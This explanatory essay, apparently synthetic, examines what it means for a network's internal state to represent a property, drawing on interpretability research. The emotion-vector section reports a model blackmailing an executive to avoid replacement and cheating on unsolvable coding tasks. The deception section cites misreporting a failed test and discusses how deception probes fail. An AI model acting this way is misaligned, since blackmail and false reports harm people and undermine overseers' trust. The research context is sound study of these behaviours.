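# What it means for a neural network's internal state to represent a property of its input

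## Background: internal states, properties and the question

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another using many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has set. Nobody writes down the rules that a trained network follows. Interpretability researchers try to recover them, mostly by studying the intermediate numbers that the network computes between input and output. They regularly report that some of these numbers "represent" a property of the input, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the state of a game board, or the colour of an object in a picture. These claims are less clear than they look because "represent" has several uses, and evidence that settles a claim under one use may not settle it under another.

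### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network works in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. A layer's activations, written in a fixed order, form a vector (an ordered list of numbers), and each place in the list is a neuron. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) calls such measured quantities "internal states", a term chosen to be neutral about whether they represent anything.

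Real vectors are long. In the language model BERT, which Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, studied, every layer produces 768 numbers for each position in the text. Two numbers are enough to show the principle, though. Suppose that a layer of two neurons goes into the following states for four nouns (the figures are invented):

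| Noun | State | Sum of the two numbers | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | (3, −1) | 2 | 4 |
| key | (1, −3) | −2 | 4 |
| dogs | (−1, 3) | 2 | −4 |
| dog | (−3, 1) | −2 | −4 |

Neither neuron alone separates the plurals from the singulars, but their sum does. The first neuron is 3 or −1 for the plurals and 1 or −3 for the singulars, so no cut-off value works. Each state is a point on a plane, and the sum measures (up to a constant factor) how far the point lies along the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1). A line of this kind is a direction in activation space. The last column measures position along the other diagonal, which separates keys from dogs. The two neurons thus carry two properties, and each neuron's activation depends on both. With 768 numbers, we still multiply each activation by the matching entry of the direction and add up the products.

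In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) give the example of a network that codes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). It could code them instead as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), and with its other weights adjusted to match, it would behave exactly as before. This holds only where no non-linear step intervenes. Non-linear steps set single neurons apart from other directions, as Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, but researchers still keep finding neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Many claims about representation therefore concern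 directions.

The language models in question are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. According to Nelson Elhage's blog Made of Bugs, these vectors are the model's state between two layers, and each layer uses them to compute an update. The layer adds this update to the existing vectors. If the vector at some position is (1, 0) and a layer computes (0.5, 2) for it, the next layer receives (1.5, 2). Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In each layer, the attention mechanism brings in information from other positions, and the rest of the layer processes each position separately. In a model that predicts text from left to right, the final vector at the last position determines the probability of every possible next token.

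### Properties, vehicles and contents

A property is a way that an input, or what the input is about, can be. Having a plural subject is a property of the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", and being red is a property of a ripe tomato. Something has a property (philosophers also say it "instantiates" the property) when it is that way itself. The state (3, −1) has its own properties, such as having numbers that add up to 2, but it is not a noun phrase and has no grammatical number.

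The vehicle is whatever does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a street map of Toronto, the vehicle is ink on paper, and part of the content is that two streets cross. Only the content can be wrong about Toronto. Writers on machine learning sometimes blur this distinction. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reports the complaint that they use "feature" for both the vehicle and the content. It is safer to use "feature" for a unit into which researchers divide an internal state, and "property" for what that unit is supposed to represent.

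A single vector is an odd choice of vehicle for a representation. Taken alone, (3, −1) has nothing to do with grammatical number, and its sum of 2 is interesting only because the vectors for singular nouns sum to −2. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore treats the vehicle as a pattern of activations, meaning the set of vectors that one part of the network produces over all the inputs of a task. Harding also divides the network in two at that part. Everything upstream turns the input into the vector, and everything downstream turns the vector into the output, so one can study separately how the state depends on the input and how the output depends on the state.

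### "The keys to the cabinet"

An English verb agrees with its subject, so a language model that has received "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) used this example for an earlier type of network. The example is useful because "cabinet", a singular noun, stands right before the verb but does not determine its form. In the version of the task that *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) sets out, the model succeeds if it gives the correct form the higher probability. According to *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), models handle plain sentences well but do worse when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb, and people find such sentences hard too. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) ran 1,200 prompts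 of this kind through six transformers ranging from 124 million to 32 billion weights.

Researchers who look inside a language model say that one of its states represents that the subject of a sentence is plural. We can infer part of this from the model's predictions alone. The phrases "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" end in the same word, and the model computes its next-word prediction from the final vector at that word's position. If it predicts "are" after the first phrase and "is" after the second, the two final vectors must differ, because identical vectors would yield identical predictions. Some information about the subject must therefore have moved from the subject noun's position to the position of "cabinet". At a middle layer, however, that information could identify the word "keys" before the model has computed that the subject is plural.

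The claim might mean only that the state varies with the property. In this example, that means the states for plural subjects differ systematically from those for singular subjects across many sentences and nouns. Any model that gets subject-verb agreement right will almost certainly have states that differ in this way.

Saying that a state represents a property might mean that some simple procedure can read the property from the state, as the sum does in the invented layer. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small model they train to predict the property from the state. A state can vary with a property without making it this easy to read. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose output carries information about which object is in view, although the brain must process that output much further before any simple method could extract the information. They compare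 this to an encrypted file, whose original text is available only to someone with the key.

A further claim is that the network relies on the state, so that its choice between "are" and "is" depends on the information about number that the state carries. Researchers test this by altering the state during a run and checking whether the verb changes. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that in Pythia-70M, a small open model, removing certain "plural" features from the states at plural subjects made the model produce singular verbs. Other features that were active on plural nouns had no effect on the verb when altered, though a probe could presumably read the plural from them just as well.

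Finally, someone may mean that the state can be wrong. Harding imagines that BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suggests the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state in BERT has content that doesn't match the sentence. Likewise, if a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", we could say that a state misrepresented the subject as singular. We could also say that the state correctly registered the number of the nearest noun and that later layers relied on the wrong noun. We can't tell which description is right from the vector alone.

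### Criteria and levels

Harding turns these ideas into three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. *Information* requires that the pattern bear information about the property. *Use* requires that the system use this information to perform its task. *Misrepresentation* requires that a state could, in principle, misrepresent the property for some input. Harding took the criteria from views that philosophers of cognitive science widely share, and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, since rival theories will specify them differently. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts all three in its account of what interpretability researchers seek.

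Baker and colleagues sort the ways several disciplines already use the word "representation" into three levels. At the first, representations as information, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. At the second, representations as usable, the state must hold information that is relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later processing could use. At the third, representations as used, the state must actually have a causal effect downstream.

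The two schemes do not match exactly, because Harding has no separate criterion for format and Baker and colleagues have no separate level for error. They argue that information alone leaves no room for error, while the other two levels do. Their example is a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches to the wrong side of an object. The person's visual states depend on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so a measure of information would not reveal the error.

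These authors do not rank their levels. They think the later levels are not necessarily more correct and need not include the earlier ones. For example, a mouse's brain state may count as usable because it stands for an imagined route through a maze, even if it carries no information about where the mouse is now. Showing that a state is used can also leave its format and content unsettled. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain mediates its strike at prey, but they still dispute the format and content of the states involved.

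### The loose and the strict use

Engineers mostly use the word "representation" in its loosest sense. Harding observes that in machine learning it often just means "intermediate activation". In this sense, every hidden layer (every layer between input and output) represents the input simply because the network computes it from the input. This loose usage is useful because it lets researchers study, for example, how cleanly a layer separates the different factors in its data without first arguing over whether the layer really represents anything.

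Philosophers tend to require more. Yetman objects that the engineers' use is too broad to pick out a useful theoretical kind, and proposes four conditions that together suffice for representation: the state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards that thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes representations from information, which it defines as always true, on the grounds that representations can be false. These definitions don't imply that a model has beliefs. Harding's criteria concern components of a system, and Yetman leaves open whether the representations in a language model are thoughts or beliefs. Models may also fail to meet a strict definition, and Harding allows that it could be entirely misleading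 to say they represent linguistic properties.

The difference matters when a laboratory announces what its model represents. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that a team at the AI company Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal states of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an internal state as a short list of active features. One of about 34 million features was often active in passages about the Golden Gate Bridge. In the loose sense, "this feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge" means that the two are correlated, which may be enough for someone who wants to detect talk of the bridge. In the strict sense, it also means that changing the feature would change what the model writes about the bridge and that the feature could be active in error, and each of these further claims needs its own evidence.

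Whether a state represents a property matters more when someone plans to act on the claim that it does. Harding supposes that GPT-3 is asked who was unwell in "The doctor told the patient she was unwell" and outputs "the patient". When "he" replaces "she", it outputs "the doctor". The natural hypothesis is that the model represents the doctor as male. A developer who wanted to remove the bias might look for a state from which a probe can read "male" and erase that information. If the model relies on the state, its answers should change. If the state represents the doctor as male only in the engineers' sense, meaning that a probe can read "male" from it, the answers may stay the same.

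## Representing a property and having it

The word "keys" puts the invented two-neuron layer into the state (3, −1), which lies above the line where the two numbers sum to zero. To claim that the state represents the noun as plural is to claim that the state has one property, lying above the line, and thereby represents the noun as having another, being plural.

Researchers can know a lot about a state's properties without knowing what it represents. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that one could locate a state, describe its geometry, alter it and trace the effects on behaviour without being able to say what distinction it marks. They suggest that language models may use distinctions for which people have no concept, though they leave open whether any model does. It is also a mistake to conclude that a state, or the model, has a property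 because the state represents that property.

### Why a state need not have the property

Something can represent a property without having it, and a single example would be enough to show this. The opposite view has some plausibility, since a painted tomato is usually red, and Aristotle described perception as taking on a thing's form without its matter.

Baker and colleagues allow that an internal state can represent something that does not exist, such as an imagined unicorn. Suppose that a language model continues a story about a unicorn and that one of its states represents the animal as a unicorn. Nothing is a unicorn, including the state, so the state represents a property it doesn't have. The same is true if the state really represents horses and horns, which do exist, because the state is not a horse and has no horn.

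The same problem arises with properties that nothing could have. The usual proof that there is no largest prime number begins by supposing that there is one. A model that continues this proof correctly presumably keeps track of the supposition in some internal state. Nothing could be the largest prime number, so no state could have that property. Anyone who holds that a state must have the property it represents has to deny that this state represents the supposition, and then explain how the model continues the proof.

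Most of the properties studied in interpretability research are common, but a vector could not have them. A vector cannot have a plural subject, because only clauses have grammatical subjects. It cannot be red, because only things that reflect or emit light have colours. The chip that stores the vector does have a colour, but that colour is the same whether the input picture shows a tomato or a lettuce.

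These arguments don't rule out a weaker principle that applies only to properties a list of numbers could have, such as number and size.

### Why having the property is not enough

A ripe tomato is red, but it does not represent red. If having a property were enough to represent it, every object would represent all of its properties, and saying that something represents a property would add nothing to saying that it has the property. Merely having a property also fails Harding's third criterion, which requires that error be possible, because an object cannot have a property incorrectly.

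A network's internal state can have a property without representing it. A layer's state (3, −1) consists of two numbers, but it does not represent the number two, because every state of that layer consists of two numbers, whatever the input.

A tomato can come to represent red, for example if someone holds it up to show a decorator which red she wants for the kitchen. Its colour stays the same, but two people are now using it as a sample.

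### Samples

Samples give the strongest support to the view that having a property matters to representing it. A paint chip, for example, represents a certain grey-green by being that shade.

A paint chip has the colour it represents, but having a property is not enough to represent it. The chip is also rectangular and made of card, and it represents neither of those properties. It represents its colour because people in paint shops use it as a sample of colour. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this relation exemplification, in which a sample both has a property and refers to it.

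It is less clear whether a sample must have the colour it represents. Suppose the paint chip has faded in a sunny window. We could say that it still represents the original grey-green, which it no longer has. We could also say that it now represents the paler colour, and so misrepresents the paint in the tin. The chip has the colour it represents only under the second description, and nothing about the chip itself seems to require us to choose that one. The code number on the back also identifies the paint, without being green.

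The chip's colour does make it easier to use. A customer can compare the chip with her curtains without knowing any code, because her eyes respond to the property that the chip is a sample of. A network's internal state could be a sample in this sense only if later layers responded to a property that the state shares with the input. Later layers respond only to numbers, so that property can't be redness or having a plural subject, but it could be a numerical property.

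### Number and size

Suppose a layer has five neurons, one for each place on a shelf. Each neuron's activation is 1 if there is a cup in its place and 0 if there isn't. Three cups might produce (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), in which three active neurons stand for three cups. A neuron in the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight of 1, adds up the results and gets 3.

Another network could have one neuron for each possible number of cups. Three cups would then activate only the third neuron, giving (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). With weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the next neuron would again receive a total of 3. If the rest of the network receives only this total, it behaves the same under both codes. Having three active neurons is therefore not what makes a state represent three.

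The sharing can still matter, because it affects what the network learns. Suppose that no training picture shows more than three cups, although cups appear in every place on the shelf. Under the one-neuron-per-place code, every neuron is active at some point, so training can set all five weights to 1. The network will then give the right total for four cups. Under the one-neuron-per-number code, the fourth neuron stays at 0 throughout training and adds nothing to the total. Its outgoing weight therefore has no effect on the error, so training leaves it unchanged, and the network's output for four cups will be whatever value that weight started with.

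The state (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) has three active neurons, but it also has two inactive ones and five in all. It counts as an instance of three only if we count the active neurons, and we count those because the next layer adds up activations. How the network uses the state determines which property is relevant, as the shop's practice does for the chip.

A state that represents an object's size does not seem to share that size. If a neuron's activation is a tenth of an object's length in centimetres, a 40-centimetre loaf gives 4 and a 15-centimetre pencil gives 1.5. The activation for the loaf is not 40 centimetres long. The activations preserve the order of the lengths, since the longer object gets the larger number, but an order is a relation among several states rather than a property of one.

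The network doesn't need the larger number to stand for the longer object either. Let x be the activation, and let the next neuron compute wx + b, where w is a weight and b a constant. Now replace x with 10 − x, w with −w, and b with b + 10w. The next neuron computes

−w(10 − x) + b + 10w = wx + b,

exactly as before. With w = 2 and b = 0, the loaf used to give 2 × 4 = 8. Its activation is now 6, and −2 × 6 + 20 is again 8. For objects up to a metre long, the network's behaviour is unchanged, although longer objects now get smaller activations.

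### The state and the whole system

It is easy to confuse "the model represents fear" with "the model is afraid", because it is not absurd to ask whether a whole system is afraid or deceptive, even though no vector is. By contrast, nobody concludes that a model is red because it represents red.

A whole system can also represent a property without having it, or have it without representing it. A novelist can represent a murderer's intentions without sharing them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a stick insect, which deceives predators by its shape, though presumably nothing inside the insect represents deception. So whether a system has a property is a separate question from whether it represents that property, and answering it requires evidence about the system.

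### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines the emotion case in detail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and comes from the company that built the model. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion. It was told not to use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers recorded the residual stream while the model processed the stories, averaged it over all the stories for one emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues, which left one "emotion vector" per word.

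The vector for "afraid" comes from stories about frightened characters. A system with no emotions could yield such a vector if it had learned to distinguish these stories from others.

The vectors often respond to something other than anyone's feelings. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. When the dose is 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers, even during the user's cheerful message. Sofroniew and colleagues take this to reflect the model's assessment of the situation, which is dangerous even though the user isn't terrified.

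They also tested whose emotions the vectors represent, using dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other speaker's. The same pattern appeared when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the AI assistant. They found no set of directions specific to the Assistant, the character that the model plays in conversation. If the same vector represents fear in the user, a character in a novel and the Assistant, its activity alone can't show that the model is afraid.

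They also did not find a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe to tell 15 emotions apart in dialogues where characters sometimes hid what they felt or talked about something else. On dialogues of the same kind, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little discernible emotion, so the researchers did not accept it as a measure of a character's lasting emotional state.

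The vectors affect behaviour. The team steered the model by adding a multiple of a vector to its internal states as it ran. In the test, the Assistant works for a company and reads emails revealing that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The team used an earlier version of the model because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it blackmailed no one. Without steering, the Assistant blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering away from it lowered it to 0%. Steering towards "calm" also lowered the rate to 0%, and steering away from it raised the rate to 66%.

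On a set of programming tasks that have no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. In one such run, the model cheated although its text showed no clear sign of desperation.

Sofroniew and colleagues call this pattern "functional emotions", meaning that the model expresses itself and behaves as a person with the emotion might, and that representations of emotion concepts cause this. The steering results support this claim about the system, but it falls well short of saying that the model has fear or desperation as people do, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. A novelist's idea of a character's desperation also shapes what the character does next, though the novelist may be calm. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise interprets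 the evidence as concerning emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, reject even the label "functional". They argue that emotions in people interpret a situation in a way that depends on context, and reorganise processing in response. Throughout an episode, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and readies the person to act. Goldenberg and Gross find partial evidence that Claude does the interpreting, but they say its emotion vectors change the output only as any other feature of the context would. They don't require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. On their view, a crowd under threat can be collectively afraid because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up.

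Some of these claims go beyond the evidence. Goldenberg and Gross infer from the fixed structure of Claude's computation that its attention does not narrow. But although a transformer's sequence of operations is fixed, the input still determines which earlier tokens the attention mechanism draws on, so researchers could measure whether an active "afraid" vector shifts attention towards threats. Persistence is also contested. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a transformer can look up earlier parts of a conversation whenever it needs them, and may not need a lasting state.

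Goldenberg and Gross propose looking for a sustained change across several kinds of processing. A useful control would be to make the same measurements while the model writes a story about a frightened stranger. If its processing changed just as much, the change would be part of representing fear. If it changed only when the Assistant itself was under threat, there would be a much stronger case that the system has something like fear.

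### Deception

Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome. That involves beliefs and goals, and *AgentDecept* (2026) likewise treats deception as depending on what an agent observed, what it represented and the context in which it spoke. A direction in activation space could track several simpler things that often accompany deception:

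| What the model does | Deception in the prompt or text | False statement | Attempt to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a story about a swindler | yes | only within the fiction | no |
| Answers correctly although told to lie | yes | no | no |
| Repeats a common error that it has learned | no | yes | no |
| Reports a failed test as passed so that the user will stop checking | not necessarily | yes | yes |

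The usual way of training a deception probe does not separate these rows. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researcher inserts a prewritten statement as the model's response, once after telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher then trains the probe to predict from the activations which instruction came before the statement. The model does not choose any of the statement's words, and no one is deceived.

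Natarajan and colleagues tested such a probe on ten sets of responses generated by Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They measured the probability that the probe scores a deceptive response higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.689. It was 0.984 where the prompt contained an explicit instruction to lie, but 0.374, worse than chance, on a set where the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned. They also cite earlier findings that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

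Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that Gemma 3 models had answered correctly, despite being told to lie, in 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive. On the same measure, the probe for the 4-billion-weight model scored 0.998 where the model had lied and 0.999 where it had answered correctly. The probe for the 27-billion-weight model scored 1.000 and 0.998. The probe evidently detects something about being told to deceive, whether or not the model then lies. Kumar allows that this could be an intention to deceive, but the scores would be the same if the model simply recognized the prompt.

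A probe trained to detect whether a model was instructed to deceive can look like a decent lie detector even if it detects only the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" agree. If honest and deceptive instructions are equally frequent, and the model lies at rate d₁ under honest instructions and d₂ under deceptive ones, the labels agree in ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂] of cases. For a model that never lies when told to be honest and lies 60% of the time when told to deceive, that is ½(1 + 0.6), or 80%. On a model's own responses in a game, probes trained on the instruction did not rank actual lying consistently.

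It can help to train probes on data that separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models, some as the ordinary assistant and some in a role such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with one of those properties. In one, the model must put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the correct answer "(13)" breaks this rule while the wrong answer "[11]" follows it. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests, and a new probe passed all three. However, the new probe aims to detect a conflict with what the model consistently says as the ordinary assistant. The researchers count the flat-earther's answers as lies in that sense, but concede that these are not clear examples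 of deception.

To show that a model is deceiving, one must first show that it believes something other than what it outputs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) partly does this by keeping a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs. It then added a hint towards a different answer and counted a switch as deceptive. This is better evidence than instructing the model to lie, because it compares the model's answers with and without the hint. But a hint can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to answer otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its answers were honest.

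The model's goal is even harder to establish. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. Researchers can test a model similarly by varying what its listener knows and checking whether its false statement changes to suit. The model's actions can also help establish its goal. If a coding agent reports that a test passed and then works around the failure in its next steps, its actions contradict its report, and conversation alone rarely provides such evidence.

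None of this evidence requires the model to have a state that represents deception, or even an explicit representation of each belief involved. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. On their view, an explicit internal representation may be sufficient for belief but isn't necessary, so a model could deceive its user even if a probe for "deception" found nothing.

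## Information in a state and how easily it can be read

A researcher records one neuron of a language model over 1,000 sentences, 500 with plural subjects and 500 with singular subjects. The neuron is active for 450 of the plural subjects and 50 of the singular ones. It tracks grammatical number imperfectly, and we can use information theory to measure how much information about number it carries.

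### Mutual information

The entropy of a property Y measures how uncertain we are about it before we look at the state. If Y takes each value y with probability p(y), its entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A balanced yes/no property has an entropy of 1 bit. Write H(Y | Z) for the uncertainty that remains, on average, once we know the state Z. The mutual information between the property and the state is the difference:

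I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

When the neuron in the example is active, the subject is plural with probability 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, and it is the same when the neuron is inactive. The neuron therefore carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the subject's number. So a state that agrees with a balanced binary property 90% of the time carries only a little over half of the property's one bit of information. At 75% agreement it carries about 0.19 bits, and at 50% it carries none.

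Mutual information differs from a rate of agreement in other ways too. A neuron that is active for 10% of plural subjects and 90% of singular ones also carries 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows the pattern can reverse it. If 90% of the sentences had singular subjects and we took "inactive" to mean "singular", a neuron that was never active would agree with the property 90% of the time but carry no information about it.

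### What information alone lets in

At the first of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish, a state represents anything it carries information about, as long as the dependence isn't spurious. Because mutual information is symmetric, causes and effects represent each other. For example, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and green leaves represent past sunlight.

A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the trouble worse for neural networks. If X is the input and t is any function, then

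I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Computing something from an input can lose information about a property of the input but can't add any. Every layer of an image classifier is a function of the pixels, so no layer carries more information about whether the picture shows a cat than the pixels do. If carrying information about a property were enough to represent it, the pixels would represent cats at least as well as any layer does. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) object that this conflicts with the purpose of training in machine learning, which is to compute features from which the label is easier to predict.

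The same holds for language. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assume that BERT never gives two words in context exactly the same vector, which is plausible for long lists of real numbers if we ignore rounding. It follows, without any experiment, that the sentence could in principle be worked out from BERT's states, so the states carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself.

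The states therefore carry full information about every property that the sentence determines, including whether its subject is plural and whether its number of letters is prime. Few people would say that BERT represents the second property, but mutual information gives no basis for treating the two differently.

Even a much simpler state carries information about several things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell's activity depends on an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small element of some texture, so the cell represents all three on the information-only view.

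There is still a good case for the permissive notion. It belongs to a long philosophical tradition, which *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) illustrates with smoke, which carries information about fire, and thermometers, which carry information about temperature. On such a theory, nothing in particular prevents a language model from representing the world, and researchers have an obvious reason to look for information in its states. The usual reply, which *Is there a future for AI without representation?* discusses, is that a rock carries information just as a thermometer does, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating temperature. The reply is fair, but it adds a condition to carrying information and doesn't remove the need for it.

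The permissive notion is also easy for researchers to apply. Baker and colleagues point out that one can look for statistical dependence in a set of recorded inputs and states before deciding anything about the system's goals. One can then compare states by whether they are sufficient for a task, meaning they keep everything in the input that the task requires, and minimal, meaning they keep nothing else. A state that is neither sufficient nor minimal is still a representation in the permissive sense, but a worse one.

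Finally, a finding of no information supports a very strong conclusion because of the data processing inequality. If a state carries no information about whether the subject is singular or plural, nothing the network computes from that state alone can depend on the subject's number. In a transformer, later layers may still get that information from another position. Most of the objections concern what follows when a state does carry information, which is the case researchers usually face.

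### Information that the sensors do not supply

One way to tighten the notion is to subtract what the system could get by just looking. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, defined such a measure more than a decade ago, for networks far smaller than today's. Their example of what to exclude is a digital camera. Its internal states match the scene closely, but its sensor fixes them completely, and taking a picture teaches it nothing that affects what it does later. They therefore define representation as the information that internal states M share with the environment E once the sensor states S are known:

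R = I(E; M | S).

For a camera, knowing S settles M, so R is zero.

They tested the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent moved along the bottom row of a 20-by-20 grid and had four upward-facing sensors with a gap in the middle, so most sensor readings were ambiguous. The blocks drifted left or right as they fell. To succeed, an agent had to combine readings from at least two moments, which requires memory. The agents were controlled by either a small neural network or a network of logic gates called a "Markov brain". The team evolved each kind of controller in 200 separate runs. Each run repeatedly copied the more successful of 100 agents, with random mutations, for 10,000 generations.

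R rose over the generations in both the Markov brains and the neural networks. Markov brain runs that ended with higher R also tended to end with better performance (a rank correlation of 0.55), and 18 of the 200 runs produced a perfect agent. The neural networks showed no significant correlation (−0.10), and their best agent made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. Marstaller and colleagues speculate that their neural networks were less able to form memories. The way they measured R may also partly explain the lack of correlation. Before calculating R, they replaced each hidden neuron's graded activation with 0 or 1, which can discard information but cannot add any, by the data processing inequality. They argue that this introduces no bias, but their argument relies on dividing the activation scale into many small intervals, and they divided it into only two.

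The measure handles the camera example, but it doesn't carry over easily to other networks. An ordinary image classifier has no memory, so its input determines all its states and R is zero for every one of them, including those in the last layer that separate cats from dogs. For a language model, R depends on what counts as the sensors. If they take in the whole text, R is again zero. If they take in only the current token, then the state at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" can score up to 1 bit for whether the subject is singular or plural, because the word "cabinet" gives no information about that. The second choice seems closer to what interests us, but it would also give a positive score to a video recorder that only stores earlier frames, because R measures memory of the environment, even when that memory is passive.

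### The same information in two formats

A late layer of a classifier differs from the pixels in how much work it takes to extract the information, and subtracting the sensors' share doesn't account for this. A small example shows the difference.

Let one unit, a, be 1 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 if it is singular. Let a second unit, b, do the same for the verb. The property of interest is whether the sentence contains an agreement error, and all four combinations are equally common:

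| Sentence | a (subject) | b (verb) | Agreement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key is | 0 | 0 | no |
| The key are | 0 | 1 | yes |
| The keys is | 1 | 0 | yes |
| The keys are | 1 | 1 | no |

A sentence has an error when exactly one of the two units is 1 (an exclusive-or), so the units together carry the full bit of information about errors. Neither unit alone carries any, because half the sentences with plural subjects are wrong, and so are half of those with singular subjects.

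A linear reader multiplies each unit by a weight, adds a constant, and reports an error if the total w₁a + w₂b + c is above zero. To get the two faulty sentences right, it needs w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. To get the two correct sentences right, it needs c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. These two sums can't both hold, so no linear reader gets all four sentences right. The best accuracy a linear reader can reach is 75%, for example with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and c = −0.5, which gets only "The keys are" wrong.

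One extra neuron removes the difficulty. Let m = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 when both units are 1 and 0 otherwise. Then a + b − 2m is 1 for the faulty sentences and 0 for the correct ones, so a linear reader that receives a, b and m can always tell them apart. The new neuron makes the information about errors linearly readable without adding to it, since a and b already carried all of it.

### Usable information

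Xu and colleagues turn this into a general measure. They begin with a set V of predictors, each of which takes a state and gives a probability to every value of the property. V might contain all linear predictors, or all networks of a certain size. It must also allow a predictor to ignore the state. The remaining uncertainty relative to V is the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true value, for the best predictor in V:

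H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[Z](Y).

(Strictly, it is the lower limit if no single predictor is best.) Usable information is the improvement over the best predictor in V that ignores the state:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions of a quantity with errors of fixed size, it reduces, up to scale, to R², the share of variance that a regression explains.

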